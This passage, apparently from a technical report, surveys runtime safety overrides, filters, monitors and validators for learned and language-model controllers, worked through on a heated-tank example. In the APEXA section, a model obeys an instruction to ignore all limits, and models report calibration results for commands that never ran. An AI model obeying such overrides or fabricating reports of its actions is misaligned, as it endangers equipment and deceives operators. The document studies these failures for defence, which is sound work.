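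The delayed heater shows why finding a barrier function can be difficult. The new command doesn't affect the next temperature, so a condition on the next value of 90 − T can't limit the command. The function 87.5 − 0.9T − 1.5p works. It is the next minute's margin under the worst disturbance, and the new command affects its next value. Ravaioli and colleagues treat such systems with a chain of barrier functions, each built from the one before, and their software calculates the derivatives automatically.

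Many machines have no known formula for an invariant set. A filter can instead simulate a backup controller taking over, and require the predicted backup trajectory to stay within the limits and end in a small set known to be safe. For the tank, the filter would choose the command closest to 10 kW that keeps the temperature at or below 90 °C if the heater then stays off, which is again 7.3 kW.

The filter removes the interlock's main drawback, because a learned component can now hold the original tank at 85 °C with a steady 4.3 kW, or at any temperature up to 89.5 °C. However, if a faulty component proposes 10 kW every minute, the filter passes on as much power as it safely can, and the tank settles at about 89.5 °C. A thermometer that reads one degree low would then let the tank exceed the limit. Designers should subtract the sensor's possible error from the limit and alert an operator if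 the filter intervenes for many minutes in a row.

Filters have other weaknesses on more complicated machines. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, warn that small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the condition on and off, making the commands jump and wearing out the actuators. If the command enters the equations nonlinearly, the optimization can take unpredictably long. It may also have no solution, for instance when two conditions conflict, so the designer still needs a fallback.

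### What each method needs

All the methods need a model of the plant, but they differ in the work they require before and during operation. The table includes Black-Box Simplex, a newer variant that does not need a verified fallback controller.

| Method | Needed before operation | Work at each decision | Sent in place of an unsafe command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A verified fallback and its recoverable region | One prediction and a membership test | The fallback's command |
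| Black-Box Simplex | One command sequence proved safe from the starting state | A check of a whole sequence | The next command of a stored sequence |
| Shield | A finite model and the solution of the game | A table lookup | A permitted action |
| Barrier-function filter | A formula for an invariant set, with derivatives | A small optimization | The nearest safe command |
| Backup-trajectory filter | A backup controller and a small safe set | A simulation and an optimization | The nearest safe command |

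Simplex or a barrier-function filter is the natural choice for the tank, since "heater off" is an easy fallback to verify and one inequality describes the invariant set. Either would run easily on a PLC. A shield suits equipment with a few discrete actions, such as pumps that are on or off and valves that are open or closed.

### Checking the fallback while it runs

A fallback controller is hard to verify when the system's equations are nonlinear. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof that the fallback is safe with checks during operation. At every step, the learned controller proposes a command, and an unverified fallback planner adds later commands that should lead to safety. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe for all time, the module stores it and sends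 its first command. Otherwise, the module discards the new sequence and sends the next command from the stored one.

Suppose the delayed tank is at 85 °C with 7 kW on its way, and the stored sequence is "heater off from now on". If the learned component proposes 4 kW and the planner adds "then off", the temperature is at most 89.5 °C after one minute and 89.05 °C after two, and then falls, so the module accepts the sequence. If the component proposes 6 kW, the tank could reach 92.05 °C, so the module rejects the sequence and switches the heater off. If the component proposes 4 kW but a faulty planner adds 10 kW after it, the tank could reach 97.6 °C in the third minute, so the module rejects that sequence too.

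The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts with a stored safe sequence, and the module replaces it only with another safe one, so the tank stays safe however badly the learned component and the planner perform, provided that the module's check and model are correct. A second theorem shows that the learned component keeps full control if it never makes an unrecoverable proposal and the planner and the check are as good as possible.

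Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16 aircraft that flew towards the centre of a circle and had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. The fallback planner used neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, these networks alone let two aircraft come within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them all at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet. This half-foot margin was enough because the simulated aircraft matched the model exactly, but it would not be enough for real aircraft in wind.

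The simulation needs far more computing time than the tank's calculation, which takes microseconds and has a minute to finish. For one aircraft, it ran about 55 times faster than real time, with a decision every two seconds. On a single processor, that allows only about seven seconds of predicted flight for 15 aircraft, which is too short for the whole manoeuvre. Late checks would not make the aircraft unsafe, because they would keep following the stored sequence, but the learned controller would rarely be in charge.

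### Too much caution

An override can keep a system safe and still make its learned component pointless. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) is an example. The method learns the plant model from data using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that provides an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the learned policy acted once and a simple linear backup controller then took over. It allows the action only if the whole range of likely outcomes stays within the limits and ends in the backup controller's invariant set.

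At the end of training, the shielded system broke no safety limits in any of ten simulated tasks, with five training runs per task. In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling, but the shield intervened at every step. The robot scored exactly 1,000 points, the full bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps, and nothing for hopping. The linear controller could stabilise the robot only near its balanced position, so the verified region was too small for it to hop.

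The performance loss was smaller but still clear in a task where a cart had to reach a target speed while balancing a pole. The shielded system averaged 31 points with a safety probability of 1, while Constrained Policy Optimization, a training method that limits safety violations only on average, scored 152 with a safety probability of 0.98. Plant operators should accept such a loss when the alternative is toxic vapour, but they should also compare the result with an ordinary controller, which may do as well without AI.

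Enlarging the certified region reduces the number of interventions. Jäger and colleagues did this for a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. They first proved that the fallback controller always recovers from a small region around the path. They then used reachability analysis to find more distant states from which the robot is guaranteed to return to that region without exceeding the one-metre limit. They repeated this for different path curvatures, so that on a gentle bend the robot doesn't have to obey limits meant for a sharp one. They also used two fallback controllers, one slow and one fast, and let the learned controller continue as long as at least one of them could bring the robot back safely.

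In simulation, the team reversed the robot's steering commands for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per configuration. When a fallback took over, the robot was on average 0.44 metres off its path with both fallbacks available, compared with 0.41 with only the slow one and 0.39 with only the fast one. Having both gives the robot slightly more freedom and takes little computation while it drives. In tests on the real robot, each decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and at most 4.1 milliseconds, within a 50-millisecond control period. The heavy computation was done beforehand and took about 100 minutes for each controller setting.

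Uncertainty about the plant can also make a shield more cautious. If the tank's designers know only that each kilowatt adds between 1.2 and 1.8 °C, they have to assume 1.8, and the limit at 85 °C drops from 7.3 to 6.1 kW. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents shields that loosen their limits as measurements reduce the uncertainty. In its main example, a train must stop before a given point, but the exact strength of its brakes is unknown. At speed v and guaranteed braking rate b, it needs a distance of v²/2b. At 30 metres per second, this is 750 metres if b is 0.6 metres per second squared, and 500 metres if measurements show that b is at least 0.9.

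The proof covers every value of the bound in advance, so the shield can use a better bound immediately. But the measurements are noisy, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. It also depends on assumptions about how the unknown quantity behaves. For example, if the shield treats braking strength as constant, wet leaves on the rails can make an earlier bound wrong.

### When the plant differs from the model

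The most serious objection to all these methods is that their proofs concern the model, which may not match the real system. For example, a safety filter that assumes the heater adds 1.5 °C per kilowatt sends 7.3 kW when the tank is at 85 °C. If the heater really adds 1.8 °C per kilowatt, the tank can reach 92.2 °C even though the filter has worked as designed.

In simulations of the delivery robot that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one control period ahead was enough to keep it within its one-metre limit, with a maximum deviation of 0.98 metres. On the real robot, the same setting failed in every configuration, with deviations of up to 11.4 metres. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and slow actuators. Predicting ten periods ahead prevented most violations, but with both fallbacks available the robot still exceeded the limit three times, by at most 11 centimetres.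 Only predicting 15 periods ahead, or three quarters of a second, kept it within the limit in every configuration.

With the prediction set to 12 periods, the team let a neural network drive a real urban test track three times. Excluding false alarms at the start and end of the track, the fallback took over about once per run, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. These results are encouraging, but the team found the margin added by the longer prediction through trial and error, and the original proof doesn't cover it. Jäger and colleagues suggest including slip and delays in the equations and proving the result again as the next step.

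For a slow process such as the tank, engineers can measure the mismatch directly by comparing each temperature reading with the range that the model predicted a minute earlier. One reading outside the range shows that the model or a sensor is wrong, and the controller should then switch the heater off. An independent interlock with its own thermometer protects the tank if this comparison also fails.

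### Learners that come to rely on the override

An override changes the data a learning component trains on. If the shield silently replaces every bad action with a good one, the component may never learn that its own choice was bad. Phan and colleagues tested this by comparing two ways of training networks to balance a simulated pendulum. In one, the system replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's action, trained the network on the replacement and continued the attempt. In the other, it recorded the network's own action with a large penalty and ended the attempt safely.

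The team then tested the networks, without help, from the same 1,000 starting positions. Every run of the networks trained on replacements ended in an unrecoverable action, while the penalised networks produced no such actions. The result was the same for two learning algorithms and when random safe actions served as replacements.

A network can keep training after installation. While the fallback steered a simulated rover, Phan and colleagues retrained the rover's network on the actions the network would have taken. In tests without the override, about 71,000 updates reduced the number of runs with an unrecoverable action from 100 in 1,000 to 8, and increased the number in which the rover reached its target from 865 to 970. That failure rate is still far too high to run the network without the override.

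Penalizing unsafe actions during training doesn't always produce a safe policy. Goodall's method cuts off all reward after the first unsafe step of a simulated attempt, yet some of his trained policies were still unsafe without the shield. The shield also allowed some violations early in training, before its model of the plant was accurate. A learned model therefore needs data from safe operation before anyone relies on it, and a plant should keep its independent interlock during training.

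Operators should log every intervention, because a component can get worse even while the number of accidents falls. They should also treat the override as permanent equipment. If someone bypasses it during maintenance, a component that has always run with it may fail within minutes.

### Experience outside the laboratory

Long trials of learned control in ordinary buildings are rare. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) counted only 43 days of earlier published tests of reinforcement learning for home heating and cooling. They tested it for another month in an occupied house in Indiana, and spent a further month testing model predictive control, which plans ahead using a fixed model of the house.

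Each controller chose a new thermostat setpoint once an hour, and the heat pump's own controls worked to reach it. Both controllers planned within hard limits on heating power, but they weighed comfort against energy. The learning controller's reward subtracted three dollars for every hour that the house was one degree away from its target.

Compared with a constant setpoint, the learning controller saved 20.9% of the heat pump's energy (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3%) and the planning controller saved 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%). The intervals overlap widely, so the trial doesn't show which saves more. The learning controller kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times, once while it was still adapting and twice around the middle of the month. A hard minimum temperature can prevent frozen pipes without keeping the house comfortable, because it allows any temperature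 above the minimum.

One month in one house is also weak evidence about rare dangers. Even if nothing dangerous happens in 30 days, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one event every ten days. To test the override, engineers have to cause faults on purpose, as the robot and rover teams did.

Military aircraft have used an automatic override for much longer. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which F-16s began to carry in 2014, takes over only when it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

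This is the Simplex idea with a human pilot in place of the learned component, and it shows that a late, decisive override can work on a real machine. One rescue isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, which would require data on the whole fleet's flying hours, the crashes the system failed to prevent and the times it took over needlessly. Even a good record with pilots might not carry over to an AI, which could fly close to the ground far more often than a trained person would.

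## Old data, delays and lost messages

Every override in the previous section depends on knowing the equipment's current state. On a network, the checker's data may already be out of date, and the equipment may change again before the approved command takes effect.

### A correct check on an old reading

Suppose the original tank's safety filter runs in the cloud, and its latest reading is 85 °C. The filter therefore approves up to about 7.3 kW, as calculated earlier. But the reading is a minute old, and the heater has been running at 7 kW in the meantime. The tank may now be at

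0.9 × 85 + 2 + 1.5 × 7 + 0.5 = 89.5 °C

and a further minute at 7.3 kW can take it to about 94 °C. No part has failed, and the filter's arithmetic is right for the reading it used.

As with the steel-jacketed heater, the filter has to account for the commands sent since the reading, which lowers the limit to 4.6 kW. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) build shields that do this by allowing only actions that are safe from every state the system could now be in.

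Longer delays make such a shield harder to compute and more cautious. In a driving simulator, computing a shield to protect pedestrians took 0.8 seconds for a system with no delay and 119 seconds for one with a 1.5-second delay. The car never broke the safety rule, but it braked earlier as the delay grew, because the pedestrian might have moved closer since the last observation.

### The interval between check and effect

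Even a check on fresh data can be out of date by the time the command arrives. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assembly station where an AI planner decides to restart a stopped conveyor. While the command is on its way, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The command is still correctly formatted, but it could now start the conveyor while the operator is working on it.

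Their timing model separates five moments: the decision, a validation, the last check, the release of the command into the plant's messaging software, and the effect on the equipment. If the last check reads a copy of the controller's state, it can't detect a pause that hasn't reached the copy yet or one that comes after the check. The team uses the term "unprotected interval" for the time during which a change can go undetected.

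In their system, each command carries its decision time, a period of validity and the conditions it relies on, such as "the line is running". A program called XAIR compares these conditions with a central copy of the plant's state and repeats the comparison just before release. In another mode, the store that holds the copy checks and records the authorization in one indivisible step. This establishes exactly which changes came before the authorization, but it doesn't shorten the interval, because the command must still travel to the controller.

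The team tested six configurations: a single server, reserved server cores, separate containers with an artificial network delay, a wide-area link, a local Wi-Fi network, and small ARM and RISC-V boards. In the main experiment, an emulated controller with a 10-millisecond scan received a pause shortly after someone submitted a restart command. With the containers, the check missed at least half of the pauses made 6 to 16 milliseconds after submission. The range was 20 to 40 milliseconds on the Wi-Fi network and 160 to at least 200 milliseconds, the longest delay tested, on the wide-area link.

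The container tests also compared three places and methods for the last check:

| Last check | Restarts on a paused line | Restarts after a pause and resume |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions, on a copy of the state | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Conditions, in the controller's scan | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Version number, in the controller's scan | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

Running the check in the controller's scan closes the interval between reading the line's state and starting the conveyor, because the same scan does both. The controller rejects the command if the line was paused before that scan, and a later pause stops the conveyor in the usual way.

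The last column needs a version number, a counter that the controller increases whenever the line's state changes. Suppose the planner made its decision at version 41. The operator then pauses the line (version 42) and resumes it (version 43). With an ordinary interlock, the controller detects that the line is running and executes the old command. A version-conditional command means "restart only if the version is still 41", so the controller refuses it. Whether it should refuse depends on plant policy, but one reason to do so is that someone may have opened a guard door or moved a part during the pause.

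The zeros follow from the design, and the other counts depend on when the researchers scheduled the pauses. For other plants, the lengths of the unprotected intervals are more useful than these counts. A repeat on OpenPLC, a software PLC, showed the same pattern. About one in six unchecked commands restarted a paused line, while neither check in the scan let one through in 180 trials. No test moved physical equipment. The OpenPLC program's counter went back to zero on restart and reused numbers after about 327 seconds, so a real plant needs a longer counter that keeps its value through restarts.

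How often decisions go out of date depends at least as much on when the plant makes them as on how long they wait. In one factory's production log, 14% of decisions made the moment a machine became idle went out of date within a minute, compared with fewer than 1% of those made at other times. Within an hour, 5 to 43% went out of date, depending on when the plant made them. A long wait in a queue, for an operator's confirmation or for a slow language model can still matter more than the network delay.

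### Valid commands refused by mistake

A version number that covers too much makes the check refuse harmless commands. If updates arrive at random at a rate λ, and a time Δ passes between the two readings of the version, the probability of refusing a valid command is

1 − e^(−λΔ)

With 100 updates a second and 10 milliseconds between the readings, this is 63%.

D'Agati and colleagues measured the effect for three kinds of version. With a version that covered the whole plant, the system refused 12% of valid commands at 20 unrelated updates a second and 64% at 100. With a version that covered only the values a command depends on, it refused none in that test, but it refused 37% when one of those values was a constantly changing pressure, even though the pressure never crossed its limit. With a version that advanced only when a condition became true or false, it refused none in either test.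 Keeping such versions up to date takes computation, however. With 10,000 registered conditions, one storage layout processed only 4.9 updates a second, which makes the copy lag further behind.

The tank's temperature changes with almost every reading, so a version number for the temperature would block nearly everything. The PLC should instead recalculate the power limit from the current reading and use version numbers for states that rarely change, such as "under maintenance".

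Validation was fast enough for the tank, which needs only one command a minute. One processor core on a small board validated 148 to 168 commands a second, and a server core validated more than 900.

A plant must never hold back a stop command because a condition is outdated, so XAIR releases stop commands without these checks. It also makes each stop cancel earlier commands for the same machine, which reduced the number of restart commands sent after the stop from 238 out of 330 to zero. Emergency stops bypass XAIR and keep their own safety-rated path.

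### Evidence from several devices

A rule that covers several devices is also hard to check because the order of events can be uncertain. *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (Koll and Abbas, 2026) assumes that each device's clock stays within a known bound of the true time. If the bound is 20 milliseconds, the order of two events on different devices is unknown when their timestamps are 40 milliseconds apart or less. The monitor therefore considers every order the clocks allow and returns all the moments at which the rule could hold. The method excludes some combinations of rules because each part might hold only under a different alignment of the clocks. *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues, 2024) offers a faster but less precise method.

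Missing messages impose a stricter limit. The earlier rule raises an alarm if three tanks each receive more than 8 kW within one minute. If tanks A and B each report 9 kW and nothing arrives from tank C, either C also received 9 kW and its message was lost, or C's heater was off and there was nothing to report. The monitor has the same evidence in both cases, but it should raise the alarm only in the first.

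Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* to prove that no monitor can always answer on time, always give a definite verdict and never be wrong. The result applies when an attacker can suppress messages and the rule needs evidence from at least two devices. A monitor that must be correct and on time therefore needs a third verdict, "unknown", which means that evidence about past events is missing. This differs from the earlier verdict "undecided", which meant that future events could still settle the outcome. If the messages that arrive prove a violation, the monitor can still report it, because the proof assumes that nobody can forge messages.

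Two mechanisms reduce the number of unknown verdicts. Each device numbers its messages, so the monitor can detect a loss when number 7 arrives without number 6. Numbering can't reveal that a device's last message was lost or that the device has gone silent, so each device also sends a regular summary with the time and its highest message number so far. If the summary is late, the monitor marks the device as unavailable. The timer for detecting late summaries has to run on the monitor's own computer, because an attacker who silences a device also stops any signal from its clock.

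The monitor then dates its verdict to the latest time for which every device's record is complete, for example "no violation up to 12:04". It can't rule out a violation after that time. During an outage, the verdict remains true but becomes less useful for control as it ages.

In a simulated swarm of four surveillance robots with nine violations, separate monitors on the robots gave a false all-clear in all nine cases, an ordinary central monitor in three, and the new protocol in none. In another test, leaving out the summaries saved only 24 of 364 bytes per device in each reporting period but produced 25 false all-clears in 72 verdicts.

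A verdict can stay "unknown" permanently if a relay station breaks down before forwarding its messages and the devices have already deleted their own copies. Devices should therefore keep each message until the final monitor confirms it. A device that someone has removed also looks the same as one that an attacker is jamming, unless its departure was recorded as a numbered message. The method assumes that devices send accurate data, so even complete records don't reveal a stuck thermometer.

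### Expiry times and watchdogs

A safe command can become dangerous if the connection fails and the controller keeps applying it. With the tank at 85 °C, running the heater at 7.3 kW is safe for one minute. If no new command arrives and the heater keeps running, the tank can reach 94.5 °C after two minutes.

Each command should therefore carry an expiry time, after which the PLC switches the heater off unless it has a new valid command. A watchdog is a timer that monitors the connection. Every valid message restarts it, and if it runs out, the controller moves to a safe state. Plants need both because a command stuck in a queue for five minutes may still restart the watchdog, but the controller can tell from the expiry time that the command is too old.

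The PLC has to compare the command's expiry time with its own clock and allow for clock error. If the two clocks may differ by two seconds, the PLC should reject a one-minute command once its measured age exceeds 58 seconds. The command's lifetime must also be longer than the normal network delay. When D'Agati and colleagues made it shorter than the delay, their system blocked valid commands.

For the tank, the plant model gives how long an approval stays valid. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) estimates this without a model by dividing the distance to the limit by the recent rate of change. At 85 °C, with the temperature changing by 2.5 degrees a minute, an approval would last two minutes. In five simulated systems, between 3.4% and 24.7% of correct approvals became invalid within eight time steps. Among the approvals that passed the new rule, at most 1.8% did.

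This is a useful estimate but no guarantee. If the tank is at 80 °C and has been changing by only 0.1 degrees a minute, the rule keeps an approval valid for 100 minutes unless engineers set a lower maximum, but full power can overheat the tank in two minutes.

A local timer also doesn't depend on a message that may never arrive. If safety depends on a remote controller's commands and the network loses some at random, engineers can only guarantee safety with a certain probability, as in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025). When a PLC switches the heater off by itself, engineers don't need to calculate how lost messages affect the shutoff.

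### Equipment that cannot simply stop

Switching off works for the tank because the tank stays safe without power or computation. In a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop, two contactors cut the power, with a calculated rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour.

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) connected a walking robot to a safety PLC through PROFIsafe, an industrial protocol that protects safety messages with sequence numbers, checksums and a watchdog. A walking robot falls over if its power is cut, so when the messages stop, this one has to stand still and keep its balance. The team interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable standstill within 1.3 seconds every time.

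Twelve successes are weak evidence about rare failures, and the stop depends on the robot's own balancing software, whose failure rate nobody has established. If the stop command arrives mid-step, the robot generally has to place its foot before it can stand still, and an abrupt halt could cause a fall.

When a message is lost, the safe response for a ventilator may be to restart. *Specification and Verification of Timing Properties in Interoperable Medical Systems* (2020) describes how doctors switch a ventilator off for a few seconds so that breathing doesn't blur an X-ray. A networked controller can pause the ventilator, take the image and restart the ventilator. But if the network loses the restart message, the patient stays without air. The pause should therefore have a time limit, after which the ventilator resumes without waiting for a message.

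A drone that loses its connection needs a local autopilot that can hover, return or land before the battery runs out. The tank in the freezing shed also needs local control, since its heater can't stay off for long. In such cases the watchdog should start a fallback controller, and everything that controller needs has to be on the device. *IOGRUCloud* (2026), a climate-control platform for greenhouses, stores growing recipes, setpoints and learned parameters on a local controller.

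### Where the last check should run

The last check should run where the state it depends on is most current and where it can still stop the effect. For the tank, that is the PLC. The other levels are still useful for different tasks:

| Place | Advantage | Weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Large computations and data from the whole site | Oldest data, and no help during an outage | Planning and long-term analysis |
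| Gateway | Data from several devices | Works on copies of their state | Rules across devices, early rejection of bad commands |
| Controller | Current readings and direct control of the actuator | Limited computing power and little data about other devices | Final check, expiry, watchdog and fallback |

A distant check also needs a larger safety margin, even if it has a complete list of past commands. The tank's filter has to allow for 0.5 degrees of disturbance over the next minute when its reading is fresh, but the possible disturbances add up to about 3.4 degrees when the reading is ten minutes old.

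*Where to Put Safety?* (Beger, Chen and Hirche, 2026) compared remote and local safety checks, alone and combined, on a simulated robot arm that had to avoid obstacles. When the delay rose from 0.15 to 0.3 seconds, the share of safe runs with a remote check fell from 92% to as low as 64%. A local filter kept at least 96% of runs safe, but it intervened late and made abrupt corrections. With remote planning and a local filter together, all 200 runs were safe and the arm moved more smoothly. This supports leaving the planning in the cloud if the local filter can overrule it.

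A local check can't cover state that another device controls. Suppose five tanks share a 30 kW supply, and each PLC measures only its own heater's power. Each could approve 10 kW because its latest copy of the total is low, and together they would overload the supply. A fixed limit of 6 kW per PLC prevents this without any messages, but a tank then can't use power that the others leave free. A gateway could lend out the spare power for a limited time, but it must not lend the same kilowatt again until the first loan has expired on the borrowing PLC's clock.

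## Checking commands and control code written by language models

The PLC can make the last check only if it can read the command, but a language model produces text. If an agent writes "warm the tank up a little", the PLC has no number to compare with a limit, so software first has to turn the text into a command with fixed fields.

### From text to a typed command

Engineers give the agent a short list of command types, each with permitted targets and values. For the tank, the list could contain "set heater power", with a number from 0 to 10 kW, and "no action". The agent fills in the fields, and a program rejects unknown commands, devices that don't exist and values out of range.

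A command can pass this check and still be wrong. Full power is a valid setting, but it overheats the tank when the temperature is already 85 °C. In *ThermoLLM*, Bhatt, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose heating and cooling setpoints for five simulated office zones every 15 minutes. The model balanced energy use and comfort better than every other controller they tested. The software accepts heating setpoints from 12 to 23.25 °C, so 12 °C for a full office in winter would pass the range check.

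*SMH-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. The simulator rejects any command with an invalid operation or value, then checks whether the right devices changed and the others stayed as they were. The second check catches valid commands that act on the wrong device, such as switching on the bedroom light instead of the hallway light. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 85% of the tasks on average but only 64% of those that involved setting up an automation.

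### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

The easiest way to add safety rules is to write them into the agent's instructions. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares this with checks in code. The agent analyses data at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and can also move the motors that position equipment in the beam. Before any motor command is sent, a program checks the target position, the limit switches, the size of the move, the speed and the duration of continuous motion.

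The team wrote 50 scenarios that called for an unsafe movement and ran them with four models on a simulated motor controller. With the rules only in the prompt, 15 of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command. Nine were excessively large moves, four had targets out of range, and in another the model obeyed an instruction to ignore all limits. With the checks in code, no unsafe command got through.

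The zero follows from the design, because the program compares numbers and wording can't affect its decisions. It doesn't extend to hazards that the five checks leave out, such as two motors colliding while each is within its own range. Refusal was the correct response in every scenario, so the test also doesn't measure how often the checks block a move that a scientist needs.

A second guard in the same system catches false reports. Models sometimes described calibration results in detail, including file sizes, when the command had never run. The guard withholds such an answer, makes the model try again and, after repeated failures, reports that nothing ran. An agent's message that the tank's heater is off is equally poor evidence, so the operator's screen should show the heater's measured power.

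*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) also concludes that prompts alone can't enforce limits on comfort, setpoints and equipment capacity. In 12 of the 15 control studies it reviewed, the language model controlled only a simulation. For the near future, it recommends that language models suggest setpoints and that a physics model approve them.

### Checking structure and simulating consequences

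*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of validator for an agent's proposals. A symbolic validator checks a proposal against a description of the plant, while a simulation-based validator tests it on a digital twin, a simulation kept synchronized with the real plant.

| | Symbolic validator | Simulation-based validator |
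|---|---|---|
| Question | Do the rules and the plant's structure permit this action? | What happens if the plant carries it out? |
| Catches | Missing devices, forbidden changes of state, wrong combinations of valves | Overheating, slow recovery, actuators already at their limit |
| Misses | Effects that develop over time | Effects outside the model or after the simulation ends |
| Cost | Almost none, so many retries are affordable | High, so only a few retries are affordable |

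Suppose the tank is at 85 °C and an agent proposes 6 kW. A symbolic validator that checks the device and the range accepts the command, and a one-minute prediction also shows no problem. But an agent that acts only when something changes may leave the heater at 6 kW for an hour. A simulation that ignores disturbances gives 87.5 °C after one minute, 89.75 °C after two and 91.8 °C after three, so a validator that runs this simulation rejects the proposal.

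The validator then returns the reason for the rejection to the agent, and the agent tries again. Vyas and colleagues recommend stating which limit the proposal violated, by how much, and which actuator was involved, because a bare "rejected" gives the agent little information for correcting the proposal. The number of attempts also needs a cap. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier system that the tutorial builds on. In that system, a conventional safety fallback takes over if no plan passes in time.

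### Five validators on a simulated chemical plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested how much validation helps when equipment fails. The simulated plant makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. It has eight ordinary control loops, 22 alarms and five pumps with standbys. Eleven independent safety functions respond to dangerous temperatures, pressures and liquid levels, and six of them stop the plant.

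The agent can change a setpoint or the feed rate, start a standby pump, or request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling. It can't change a trip threshold or bypass a safety function. The safety functions stay active in every run, so the experiment mainly measures how often the agent avoids a shutdown, not how often it would cause an accident if nothing else protected the plant.

There are 20 scenarios, ten with a single fault and ten with two or three. The faults include failed pumps, leaks, a stuck heater and a pressure sensor that reads too low. Any fault that would stop the plant lasts until after the plant would have stopped, so the agent can't succeed by waiting. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

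When a monitor detects a fault, the agent receives a diagnosis and relevant facts about the plant, then proposes up to three commands. It has at most four attempts to get a proposal accepted. The team compared five configurations, all of which first check that the commands are well-formed and within range:

- **No validation:** the plant carries out the first well-formed proposal.
- **Language-model judge:** a second call to the same model approves or rejects the proposal.
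- **Digital twin:** a 30-minute simulation shows whether the proposal restores normal operation. If no proposal does, the validator sends the best one that still improves on doing nothing.
- **Gates T0 to T3:** fixed rules check a written justification for each command.
- **Gates T0 to T4:** the same rules, followed by a 30-minute simulation.

One scenario shows why the range check isn't enough. Liquid was leaking from the drum that collects condensed vapour, and an agent without validation lowered the drum's level setpoint. The value was within range, but the control loop responded by drawing off more liquid. The plant stopped at about minute 23, compared with minute 46 without an agent. With the digital twin, the agent reduced the feed and changed a column temperature setpoint instead, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

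### The gates, one by one

The gates come from a framework called ADMIT (Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions). With each command, the agent submits a record of its evidence, the hazard it is addressing, the checks it has made and its reasons. A program compares the record with a trusted log of measurements, alarms and equipment states. The language model's own diagnosis doesn't count as evidence. Applied to the tank, the gates would work like this:

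| Gate | Requirement | A tank proposal that fails |
|---|---|---|
| T0, record | The record is complete and its references are valid | "Set 5 kW", with no record attached |
| T1, evidence | The trusted log contains the evidence that this command needs | More power "because the tank seems cold", with no temperature reading |
| T2, hazard | The record names the relevant hazard | More power, with no mention of the vapour |
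| T3, permission | The agent has the authority, the plant is in a suitable mode, and the agent has followed the procedure | A new setpoint without first checking the thermometer, as the procedure requires |
| T4, consequences | The simulation stays within the limits and keeps enough margin | 6 kW at 85 °C |

T3 also checks the agent's stated confidence, whether the action is reversible and, for riskier actions, whether there is a recovery plan. A harmful command can pass the first four gates because none of them predicts what the command will do.

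T4 makes that prediction. For a measured quantity s with an upper limit L and a normal value s₀, the margin is

m = (L − s) / (L − s₀)

This is 1 at the normal value, 0 at the limit and negative beyond it. For a lower limit, the formula is (s − L) / (s₀ − L). The plant's margin is the smallest of all these values. The program simulates 30 minutes with the proposed action and 30 minutes without it, and takes the lowest margin in each run. It rejects the action if the first run crosses a limit, or if

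lowest m with the action < lowest m without it − 0.2

If the tank normally runs at 80 °C, its margin is (90 − T)/10. With the heater at 4 kW, the temperature stays at 80 °C and the margin at 1. Raising the power to 4.3 kW brings the tank to about 84.3 °C after 30 minutes, where the margin is 0.57. The gate rejects 4.3 kW, although the tank could safely stay at that temperature, and accepts 4.1 kW, which leaves a margin of 0.86.

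Because this rule compares each proposal with the current power setting, a series of small increases can pass where one large increase would fail. Six steps of 0.1 kW, each reducing the margin by about 0.15, would take the tank from 80 to 89 °C. Also requiring every proposal to keep a fixed minimum margin would prevent this.

T4 can also be too strict in an emergency. If the plant will stop no matter what the agent does, T4 rejects an action that would only delay the stop, whereas the digital-twin configuration can accept it. The extra minutes might give an operator time to repair the fault.

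### What validation changed

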